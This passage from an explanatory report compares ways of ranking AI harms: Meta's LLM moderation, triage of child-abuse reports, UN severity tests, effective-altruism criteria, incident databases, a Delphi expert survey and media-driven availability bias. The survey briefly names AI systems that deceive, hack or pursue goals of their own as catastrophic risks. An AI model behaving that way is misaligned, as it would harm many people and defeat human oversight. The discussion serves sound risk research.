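Ranking matters less if fewer posts reach a human reviewer. In early 2025, Meta was using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to take posts out of the review queue when it was highly confident that they broke no rule. Meta (2026) then announced that it would move much more of the work to such systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those about appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

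Language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to a *Financial Times* report covered in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten requests for some types of content by the end of 2026. The same report put the expected savings at billions of dollars a year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, though Meta says its aim is better quality.

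Meta has substantial evidence of better quality in some areas. One system stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught before. Another found twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta says that, on average across its latest tests, the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations.

Employees gave the *Guardian* a different account in November 2026, complaining that layoffs had left "skeleton teams" and that the software misses nuance, especially outside English, and removes legitimate posts (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, 2026). Repro Uncensored, which monitors censorship, recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's services in the first half of 2026, against 210 in all of 2025. The group counts only cases it hears about, so its figures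 are weaker evidence than a random sample would be. Meta denies political bias and said the same rules apply to everyone, in a statement quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

Both sides could be right. Suppose people make mistakes at the same rate in every language, and 90% of posts are in languages the software handles well. If the software makes 20% fewer mistakes than people on those posts and 50% more on the rest, it still makes 13% fewer overall. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but covering a language is easier than judging a joke in it. Error rates for each language would settle much of this dispute and show whether the old gap between countries has closed.

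### Child-abuse reports as an overloaded queue

Severity is little help in sorting a queue when nearly every item is severe. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material to NCMEC. Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent 1.7 million reports in the first quarter of 2025 and more than 2.6 million in the last quarter. That last-quarter total was about 20 times the number OpenAI sent in the first half of 2026.

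Meta divides the reports into two groups. In the last quarter of 2025, more than two million concerned photos and videos that people had shared or re-shared. More than 660,000, or about 7,000 a day, concerned inappropriate contact with children. The second group looks more urgent, but its reports range from an adult asking a child for a picture to a child in apparent immediate danger, and Meta doesn't publish how many fall at each end.

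The first group is hard to sort too. A re-shared picture may show a victim the police found years ago, or one nobody is looking for yet. If software made the picture, there may be no child to find. The number of views is a poor guide, because a new picture that one abuser sends to another may have only one viewer and be the only clue to where a child is.

A hypothetical police unit receives 1,000 reports a month and has time to open 200. In 20 of the 1,000, a child is in immediate danger. If officers open reports in the order they arrive, they can expect to reach four of those children. Suppose companies then send another 1,000 reports a month, of which only two involve a child in immediate danger. The unit still has time to open only 200, so it can now expect to reach about two of the 22 children.

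Companies would help more by labeling reports better than by withholding the extra ones, which would be illegal and would keep two urgent cases from the police. Suppose companies marked 150 of the original 1,000 reports as involving an adult trying to meet a child, and those 150 included 15 of the 20 urgent cases. Officers who opened the marked reports first would reach at least 15 children instead of four, with no extra staff. Companies are well placed to add these labels because they can often see the messages and the account's history before the police can.

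## How do civil society groups and outside experts rank AI harms?

Civil society groups and outside researchers rank harms using principles, public records of incidents or expert opinion. They can't rank harms the way Meta ranks posts, because they rarely see a company's queues, logs or user reports. Human-rights groups mostly ask how badly people could suffer, while some charitable funders ask where the next dollar would help most, so a harm near the top of one list can be near the bottom of the other.

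### The UN severity test

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, set out what companies owe the people they affect. Facebook's Miranda Sissons cited them in defence of the company's country tiers. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025) explains how to apply them to generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. (BSR is a nonprofit consultancy whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.) Under the principles, the severity of a harm depends on three things:

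- **Scale:** how grave the harm is.
- **Scope:** how many people it affects.
- **Irremediability:** whether anyone can restore the victims to the position they were in before, or an equivalent one.

Suppose a chatbot leaks the addresses of 30 people who are hiding from violent former partners, while a shopping agent overcharges 30,000 customers by $20 each. The overcharging has a much larger scope, but the company can refund everyone. The leak ranks first under the test because nobody can make the addresses secret again, and one of the 30 could be killed.

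A company that can't deal with everything at once should start with the most severe harms and those that a delay would make impossible to remedy. On the usual reading of the principles, low probability doesn't offset high severity, so the leak would still come first even if it had only a one in 50 chance of happening. BSR's guide gives likelihood more weight, putting first the harms that are "most severe and likely", along with those that can't wait. The difference matters most for catastrophes, which come first on the usual reading however unlikely they are.

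The test counts only harm to people, so a lawsuit or a bad headline can't raise a harm's rank. BSR also asks assessors to consult those affected and to look for groups at particular risk. These include people disadvantaged by law or local custom, people in poverty, and people who have to stay hidden, such as the 30 people with leaked addresses. A team that relied on user reports might not hear from any of those 30, because people in hiding may never complain.

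BSR tells assessors to consider how small harms add up. One sexist stereotype from an image generator does minor damage, but BSR warns that if the generator produces them consistently for years, the pictures could contribute to a rise in violence against women. A reviewer grading one picture at a time would miss this. BSR's test covers such cases better than the developers' screens for severe dangers, which tend to leave out slow harms. But it's hard to work out how much one image generator contributed to a rise in violence, and BSR acknowledges that human-rights assessments are more qualitative than quantitative.

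BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) applies the principles to the whole industry, from the suppliers of training data to the people who type questions into chatbots. It groups the main risks under six headings:

- equality and non-discrimination
- access to information
- privacy
- economic, social and cultural rights
- bodily integrity
- freedom of thought and opinion

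BSR calls these risks "salient", which in human-rights work means the most severe rather than the most noticeable. *A UN Report on AI and human rights highlights dangers* (Lazzaro, 2024) describes a UN taxonomy covering ten rights that generative AI may harm. Lists this broad help a team find harms it has forgotten, but the team would need much finer categories to decide how to divide its staff.

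The assessment is more specific about who has to act. To stop a chatbot producing hate speech, the company running it may need new filters, the model's developer may need to retrain the model, and a data supplier may need to clean its datasets. Each controls only part of the solution. BSR also found that the companies closest to a harm are often small and lack the staff or skills to deal with it.

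Outsiders can rarely check how companies use the test. BSR has assessed AI products for several years, but it says few such assessments had been published in full before its own in 2025. A company can therefore say that it ranks harms by the UN principles without revealing which harms it postponed.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Its funders look for problems that are important (solving them would do a lot of good), tractable (more work would make progress) and neglected (few others are working on them). The careers charity 80,000 Hours has popularised a version of this test in which the three factors multiply:

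harm averted per extra dollar = (harm averted per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more spending) × (% more spending per extra dollar)

The units in the middle cancel, leaving marginal benefit per dollar, the basis of the fourth ranking rule. The last factor measures neglectedness, because an extra dollar is a larger percentage of a small budget than of a large one. This test is convenient for outsiders because a funder can often find out roughly what others spend on a problem, even if it can't yet estimate what a particular project would achieve.

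Sexual deepfakes (realistic sexual images of a real person made without their consent) show how far this test can differ from the UN's. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 20,000 victims a year and every 1% increase in spending prevents 0.1% of cases. If governments and charities already spend $100 million a year, another $1 million is a 1% increase and spares 20 people. If they spend only $5 million, the same donation is a 20% increase and spares 400. A funder might pass over deepfakes in the first case and put them near the top in the second.

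The UN test gives the same result in both cases. The humiliation is grave, 20,000 people suffer it, and nobody can retrieve every copy of an image.

Both answers can be right, because the people asking are in different positions. A company whose image generator made the pictures can't use the $100 million that charities already spend on the problem as an excuse. A donor who has harmed nobody is freer to give where the money helps most. A safety team at a developer is in both positions, so it has reason to use the UN test for harms its own products cause and the funders' test to decide what its remaining staff should work on.

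Neglectedness is also easy to misjudge. A problem may have nobody working on it because nobody has found anything useful to do, and a well-funded problem may still need work because the money is badly spent. The judgment also depends on how the funder defines the problem, since almost anything looks neglected if it is defined narrowly enough. Many people work on online fraud, but perhaps none of them works on fraud that uses cloned voices speaking Tamil. If a bank's ordinary checks would stop both, the narrower problem isn't neglected.

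### Is resilience the most neglected defence?

Defences, like harms, can be neglected. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue for a broad range of defences against AI risks, of which alignment (getting models to do what people intend) is only one. They call resilience (society's ability to withstand damage and recover from it) "the most neglected component today" and want it to become central. Banks add to resilience when they delay suspicious transfers, and hospitals do so when they prepare to keep working through computer failures.

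Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they're right, making one company's model safe leaves many others for criminals to use, and attempts to stop dangerous models from spreading will only partly succeed. They also think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society, more than technical progress will. On that view, much of the damage depends on what banks, hospitals and regulators do.

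The scam example from the start supports them. Scammers can avoid one chatbot's filter by switching to another, but a bank's delay on suspicious transfers works no matter which chatbot wrote the message.

Their argument is weaker for harms that spread faster than institutions can respond. If someone used AI to start a deadly outbreak, better hospitals would save lives, but a safeguard that prevented the outbreak would save far more. Neglect is also only one of the three factors. To show that resilience deserves the next million dollars, someone has to estimate how much damage the money would prevent. Kapoor and colleagues are starting a nonprofit research group, STABL, that plans to measure specific harms and study ways to improve resilience. Running the group gives them a stake in the answer, but its research may also produce the missing estimates.

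### Ranking from incident records

Other researchers start from harms that have already happened. CSET designed its harm framework so that different people would record AI harms in the same way. A harm counts only if it is directly linked to the behaviour of an AI system. Users classify each harm as tangible or intangible, and add their own categories if needed. CSET has used a version of the framework to label cases in the public AI Incident Database.

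CSET's framework sorts harms without ranking them, because CSET left severity and spread to later versions. A team that only counted the sorted cases would probably overrate tangible harms, which CSET says are easier to detect, and would miss much of the damage that builds up slowly. For example, sexist pictures may do serious harm over time, but nobody can link one assault directly to one picture.

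*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) ranks harms using incident data. It uses ordered grades of severity rather than precise scores, partly because curators of the AI Incident Database have often rated the same incident differently. Two people may agree that a death is worse than an injury, and an injury worse than an insult, even if they can't agree on how much worse.

Vei and colleagues used people's annotations of the harms in cases from AIAAIC, another public collection of AI incidents and controversies. News coverage influences which cases get into such a collection. For each type of harm, they measured whether the cases cluster at a few severity grades or spread evenly across the scale, using a variant of the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, so Vei and colleagues recommend dealing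 with them most urgently. The ranking stayed stable when they changed the order of the grades or added errors to the annotations.

The stability is reassuring, but the measure captures concentration rather than total damage. On ordered grades, it closely tracks the older Criticality Index, which is essentially an average rank, so it ignores the number of cases. On a scale where 1 is trivial and 5 is a death, a type of harm with ten cases, all deaths, averages 5. A type with 1,000 cases, 100 of them deaths and the rest trivial, averages only 1.4, although it caused ten times as many deaths.

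Averaging ranks also treats every step on the scale as equal, which ordered grades are supposed to avoid. The method is therefore better at finding harms that are usually serious when they occur than harms that do the most damage overall. Alongside a count of the worst cases, it could help a charity decide what to investigate, but it can't show which harms anyone could prevent.

### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

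Incident records don't cover disasters that haven't happened, so Saeri and colleagues at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed experts in a Delphi study. The study had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 of the 272 completed every round. Saeri and colleagues received funding from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which reviewed the study's design. They say the bank didn't influence the data or the analysis.

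For each risk they knew well, experts divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The researchers defined the levels for ten areas of harm, three of which were:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
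| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

A loss of $50 billion doesn't fit any level. The researchers originally set the catastrophic level at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. They left the level below unchanged, which created a gap between the two.

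These five risks had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Experts who knew it well | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Reckless competition | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
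| Concentration of power | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 10% or less |

"Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception or hacking that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or a model pursuing goals of its own. "False information" covers falsehoods that AI systems spread without anyone intending it. The study has a separate category for deliberate disinformation.

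The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe if governments and companies added no new safeguards. They estimated that "pragmatic" safeguards would lower average severity by 0.36 to 0.53 points, depending on the risk, but that every risk would still have at least a 5% chance of catastrophe.

The safeguards also changed which risks looked worst. Environmental harm, which wasn't in the original top five, tied for the highest chance of catastrophe at 12%, and inequality and unemployment followed at 11%. Some experts argued that data centres would keep using large amounts of energy whatever anyone did, and that automation would keep enriching the owners of AI. The estimate for environmental harm is less reliable than most because only 34 experts knew the subject well, the fewest for any risk.

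Saeri and colleagues describe their ranking as based on perceived danger, not on costs and benefits. They didn't ask what the safeguards would cost or which would work, so a team would still have to figure out what it could do about each risk.

### An order or a tie?

The top five average severities differ by only 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and three of them are identical to two decimal places. A different group of experts rated each risk, so a gap that small could easily be due to who was in each group. The intervals for the chance of catastrophe also all overlap, even those for dangerous capabilities and false information. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two risks are equal, but it is sensible to treat the five as tied.

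The ranking also depends on the measure. Reckless competition ties for first by average severity but is only fourth of the five by chance of catastrophe. This can happen because averages don't show how spread out the answers are. Suppose one risk is equally likely to reach level 3 or level 4, and another is equally likely to reach level 2 or level 5. Both average 3.5, but the first can't cost more than $10 billion, while the second has a 50% chance of costing at least $100 billion. A team that cared about expected harm would rank the second far higher.

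Several of the five categories also overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Reckless competition causes much of its harm by making the other dangers more likely. A team that gave each category its own programme might duplicate some of the work.

The experts agreed much more on extreme ratings than on in-between ones. When they rated how vulnerable different groups were to each risk, they reached consensus on 81% of the "extremely vulnerable" ratings but only 14% of the "moderately vulnerable" ones. Consensus required, among other things, that at least 90% of answers fall within one point of the median. The experts considered users and the wider public the most vulnerable, and suppliers of computing power and data the least. They rated information, finance and national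 security as the most exposed sectors.

The study gives a team good reason to have a plan for each of the top five risks, but almost no reason to assign more staff to the first than to the fifth.

### Why did overreliance rank both 8th and 20th?

Each of the 272 experts could name up to three top concerns. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have appeared on 12.5% of the lists. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first but appeared on only 26.8% of the lists, followed by concentration of power (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared reality (21.6% each).

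Overreliance, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked 8th among concerns but 20th by severity. Reckless competition and false information were in the top five by severity but not among the top five concerns.

Saeri and colleagues offered two explanations for the gap: salience, and concerns not fully captured by the severity scale. The scale lends some support to the second, because none of its ten areas of harm is psychological. An expert who feared that chatbots would leave millions of people lonelier had no obvious place to record that concern. Anthropic's harm framework, by contrast, has separate dimensions for psychological harm and for autonomy.

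The same problem affected another of the 24 risks, the welfare of AI systems. The scale covered only harm to people and their surroundings, and some experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and warned against taking its low ratings to mean it's unimportant.

The salience explanation depends on experts choosing risks outside their own fields, so it can be tested. Of the 272 experts, 111 knew overreliance well enough to rate its severity. If they picked it as a top concern about as often as the other 161 did, unfamiliarity can't be the cause. If the other 161 picked it at a much higher rate, salience becomes much more plausible. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone could check. Until someone does, the missing category seems at least as good an explanation as salience, and a team shouldn't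 drop overreliance just because it ranked 20th.

### Why are the estimates so much higher than forecasters'?

Forecasting tournaments, in which people compete or collaborate to predict events, have produced far lower estimates. Saeri and colleagues report that tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. Their own experts' estimate for dangerous capabilities was 21.5%, about 60 times the higher figure.

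Much of the gap may come from definitions. One of the tournaments counted only events that killed about 800 million people, while the Delphi study counted events that caused a million deaths or a $100 billion loss. A cyberattack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count only in the Delphi study, so both sets of estimates could be right.

Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that they recruited specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate predictions. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme events much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. People worried about AI may also be more willing to answer a long survey about its dangers. Only 163 of the 826 experts whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey.

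Saeri and colleagues defend their results by saying they are within a factor of ten of estimates on forecasting platforms. They cite a question on the platform Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. This is only a rough check, because 1,000 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million.

The estimates also look high when taken together. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because the catastrophes are probably correlated and the survey didn't ask for a combined estimate. Even so, the survey form may have raised the figures, because someone dividing 100 points among five boxes might put five or ten in the catastrophe box just to acknowledge that a catastrophe is possible.

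A summary can easily omit these cautions. MIT's web page about the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that 18 of the risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe, while the paper describes the same numbers as expert belief, not "calibrated real-world frequencies". The experts finished their estimates in November 2025, nine months before OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, so some of them might now give a higher figure for cyberattacks.

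A team that used these percentages to calculate expected harm could get a badly wrong answer. The scale puts a $100 billion loss on the same level as a million deaths, or $100,000 per death, while the scale of Wisakanto and colleagues usually equates one death with $10 million. If most of the experts were thinking of financial losses, multiplying 21.5% by a million deaths would greatly overstate the expected deaths. It would be safer to ask about deaths and money separately, and to ask good forecasters as well as specialists.

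## How do vivid cases and news coverage shift the ranking?

The experts in the Delphi study may have ranked overreliance higher by concern than by severity partly because it came to mind easily. Psychologists have studied how ease of recall affects judgment since the 1970s, mostly with words, names and causes of death. Economists have shown that news coverage can change how a government spends money. There is less evidence about safety teams, and much of it comes from leaks and former employees.

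### Ease of recall, dread and repetition

In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. In one experiment, they asked 152 people whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people chose first for most of the letters. It's much easier to think of words that start with K than words with K as the third letter. In another version of the experiment, offering money for accuracy made no difference.

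They also played people a list of 39 names, with 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of 99 listeners, 80 wrongly thought the list had more names of the famous people's sex. Another group, who had to write down the names they remembered, managed an average of 12.3 famous ones (out of 19) but only 8.4 of the others (out of 20). A harm with a named victim may likewise be easier to remember, and so seem more common, than one that staff know only from a spreadsheet.

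People can usually judge how common a harm is by how easily they recall examples, because common things tend to be easy to recall. This fails when something other than frequency makes a case memorable, such as a child's death or a week of headlines.

Some hazards also seem riskier because they inspire dread or are unfamiliar, as the psychologist Paul Slovic described in *Perception of Risk* (1987). People dread hazards that seem uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many at once. Hazards seem unfamiliar when they are new, poorly understood or slow to show their effects. The public's risk ratings followed dread most closely, while experts' ratings followed expected deaths per year. For example, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, but experts ranked it 20th. An AI model that helps someone make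 a biological weapon is both dreaded and unfamiliar, unlike an agent that overpays an invoice.

Dread can reflect a value judgment as well as an error. Someone who knows the expected number of deaths can still think it worse to lose a thousand people in one uncontrollable event than to lose them one at a time. A team can include that view in its severity score, but it shouldn't also raise its likelihood estimate because the event is frightening.

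Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explained how repetition can lead to more repetition. People who know little about a danger adopt what others seem to believe, and people with doubts keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Each new statement makes the danger easier to recall, which persuades more people to speak about it.

This could easily happen in a company. Suppose an engineer brings a viral story about a chatbot to a meeting, and two colleagues who know nothing else about the problem agree that it's urgent. A fourth person has seen data suggesting the problem is rare but says nothing for fear of sounding callous. The manager sees three worried people and no objections, although their only evidence is that story.

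### Love Canal and the EPA's priorities

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a dump containing more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. The local press ran frightening stories, and a resident, Lois Gibbs, organised protests that reached national television. In May 1980, the *New York Times* reported on its front page a study that had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Someone had leaked the study before other scientists could review it, and they later rejected it. That same month, residents held two officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families.

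Congress then passed the Superfund law to clean up abandoned waste sites, at a planned cost of $1.6 billion over five years. By 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. Kuran and Sunstein wrote in 1999 that nobody had proved that the contamination ever posed a significant risk to anyone.

An unproven danger may still be real, and officials in 1980 had to decide before most of the reassuring studies existed. The EPA had already been drafting a law on waste sites when the coverage began, so the publicity didn't create the concern, though it probably made the programme larger and faster.

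In 1987, the EPA found that Americans ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems, above pesticides and indoor air pollution. For *Unfinished Business*, a report the agency published that year, about 75 of its staff compared 31 problems. They generally judged waste sites to be a low or medium risk and put indoor radon, a radioactive gas, among the worst causes of cancer. The agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the staff's estimates. The staff had little data on many problems and relied heavily on judgement, so their ranking doesn't prove that the public was wrong. But the case shows that an agency can employ people to estimate risks and still spend its money in a different order, partly because Congress sets its budget and writes the laws it must enforce.

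### News coverage and causes of death

*Charting Death* quotes a 1979 study by Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic, who compared newspaper articles with death statistics. Diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicides did, but the newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on all diseases together. The homicide articles were also more than twice as long.

News coverage still doesn't reflect how often different causes kill people. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of those deaths but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. The three outlets' coverage was similar despite their political differences.

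In one year of *New York Times* coverage, terrorism's share of the coverage was over 18,000 times its share of the deaths. That ratio is shaky because terrorism killed only 16 people in the United States that year, and many of the articles may have been about attacks abroad. Gardiner and Allan's *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death* describes a longer study by Calvin Isch, who searched 823,406 articles from 1999 to 2020, so one unusual year affects the results less. Isch found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism, which means a terrorism death received over 11,000 times as much coverage as a heart disease death.

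Skewed news coverage may skew people's beliefs. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people to estimate deaths from 41 causes. They concluded that people overestimated dramatic causes, such as tornadoes, and underestimated less dramatic ones, such as diabetes. They suggested that news coverage might be one reason, and textbooks have repeated the finding ever since.

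The part of the finding about people's beliefs has held up badly. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the original American data along with repeat studies from Germany and Switzerland. News coverage favoured dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people's estimates did so reliably only in the American study. The combined data favoured no difference between people's estimates for dramatic and quiet causes. Further analysis suggested that people relied more on deaths among those they knew than on the news. The samples were small (74, 45 and 85 people), and Pachur compared only the order in which people ranked the risks, which could hide some errors in how large they thought the risks were.

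So a safety team can't assume that its staff believe whatever the news repeats. But people may rely more on the news to judge AI harms than to judge causes of death, because most adults know someone who has had cancer or heart disease, while few know anyone whose shopping agent paid a forged invoice. Staff who read user reports every week have something closer to personal experience, so the news may sway them less than it sways an executive who sees only the headlines.

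### When competing news changed disaster relief

News coverage can affect where money goes even if it doesn't change what most people believe, although this is hard to prove. Worse disasters attract both more journalists and more aid, so coverage and aid would rise together even if coverage had no influence on officials.

In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Eisensee and Strömberg tested whether news coverage affects American relief by checking what else was in the news during about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. Events such as the Olympic Games take up airtime without changing how badly disaster victims need help. Eisensee and Strömberg found that relief depended on whether a disaster coincided with such events, and argued that the only plausible explanation was that the other news crowded out coverage of the disaster.

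Marginal Revolution's *What determines foreign aid after a disaster?* (2005) describes a study of 2,337 disasters by three political scientists. After accounting for the size of the disaster and other factors, they found that each *New York Times* story was associated with more than $500,000 in extra American relief. But reporters and officials might both have been responding to something the researchers didn't measure. The Olympics comparison largely avoids that problem, so it is better evidence that coverage causes spending.

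Coverage also depends heavily on the type of disaster. *Natural disasters and news media bias* (2017) quotes Eisensee and Strömberg's estimate that 38,920 people would have to die in a food shortage to get the same expected coverage as one person killed by a volcano. They concluded that media coverage brings extra relief to victims of volcanoes and earthquakes at the expense of people facing epidemics, droughts and hunger. Many AI harms are more like a food shortage than a volcano, because they build up slowly, no single day is newsworthy, and the victims may never learn that others were harmed in the same way.

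### How a headline reaches a safety team's budget

News coverage gives a company reasons to move staff that are separate from the harm to customers. Suppose two faults in the shopping agent each cost customers $1 million a year. One mostly affects people in New York, and the other affects people in a country where few journalists write about the company. If the New York fault has a 10% chance of causing a scandal that costs the company $20 million in sales, it adds $2 million to the company's expected loss. The finance director then has a strong reason to fix the New York fault first, even though customers lose the same amount from each. This ranking is consistent with ISO's definition of risk, which is based on the organisation's own objectives.

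Lawsuits add legal costs and keep a harm in the news, as they did at Love Canal. Politicians respond to coverage too, especially near an election. New York's governor was in a close race for re-election when he agreed to relocate the first 239 families. An AI developer might receive a letter from a minister, or its chief executive might ask the safety team to report within days on what it is doing. OpenAI faced political questions and lawsuits after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, though it had apparently started revising its criteria for police referrals before the attack.

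Sophie Zhang, a data scientist who left Facebook in 2020, described this pressure in detail. She worked mostly alone, on top of her main job, to find networks of fake accounts that governments used to mislead their own citizens. According to New America's *Meta's Missteps* (2023), she asked for more support and was told that the company couldn't spare the resources.

In an exit memo that BuzzFeed News published in part, Zhang wrote that cases rose in priority when someone threatened to go to the press. She also recalled a manager arguing that if the problems she worked on were important, they would already have attracted attention and become a "press fire". By that reasoning, a harm that hurt many people in a country with few reporters could be dismissed as unimportant because it had received no coverage.

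Facebook disputed Zhang's account. It told BuzzFeed News that it had specialist teams for this work, had removed more than 100 networks of coordinated fake accounts, and investigated the issues Zhang raised. In 2021 it told the *Guardian* that it fundamentally disagreed with her description of its priorities. The 100 removals are good evidence that Facebook did substantial work on the problem, but they don't show whether the threat of bad press determined which networks it removed first.

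Comments by other employees, in the internal documents that Frances Haugen leaked, partly support Zhang. One employee wrote that people took an interest in fixing something only after it failed, often spectacularly, and that the company rewarded heroes more than those who made heroes unnecessary. Almost 900 colleagues "liked" the comment, a sign of widespread frustration, but it was about failures of every kind, not specifically harms in the news.

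### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of AI companies often argue that warnings about human extinction distract from harms such as biased decisions and fraud. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quotes the editorial's complaint about discussing "tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". This is plausible because attention and money are limited, but talk of extinction could also take attention from subjects other than AI, or make people more interested in AI's dangers generally.

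One version of the argument is that talk of extinction creates hype and investment, which then distract people from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. It adds that companies care a great deal about immediate harms that affect their brands. That fits Zhang's account, although concern for brands would keep attention only on the present harms that make the news.

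Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on members of the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines and introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

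The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants in every group considered more likely than extinction. In the May experiment, people who read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. In the larger June experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

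This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, but it can't show what years of coverage do. The main questions also let participants rate every danger as serious, while a manager with two free engineers can't assign someone to every danger. Hoes is more careful than the paper's title, saying in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that talk of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

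Grants from 2023 offer some evidence on funding. In May, leading AI scientists and executives signed a widely reported statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In August, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Ford's 2021 grant had been $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount rose from about $114,000 to $443,000. Ford also increased its yearly support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also studies present harms. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on such harms.

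Policy from the same period gives mixed evidence. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 and since revoked, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. In early November, the British government's AI Safety Summit held four discussions of risk, three on subjects related to catastrophe and one on democracy and civil rights. The organisers said that national governments and existing international talks were better suited to dealing with present harms.

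The grants make an immediate collapse in funding for present harms look unlikely. But foundations take months to approve a grant, and they might have given more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Neither the grants nor the experiments show how AI developers divided their own staff. A company could move five engineers from preventing fraud to preventing the misuse of AI for biological weapons, even while public concern about fraud and donations to outside groups both rose. Detecting such a shift would require staffing figures for each harm from before and after the debate began.

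Vivid present harms may also displace discussion of extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the extinction statement and the British summit, but rose in late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. In a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, those about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction did worst in every demographic group.

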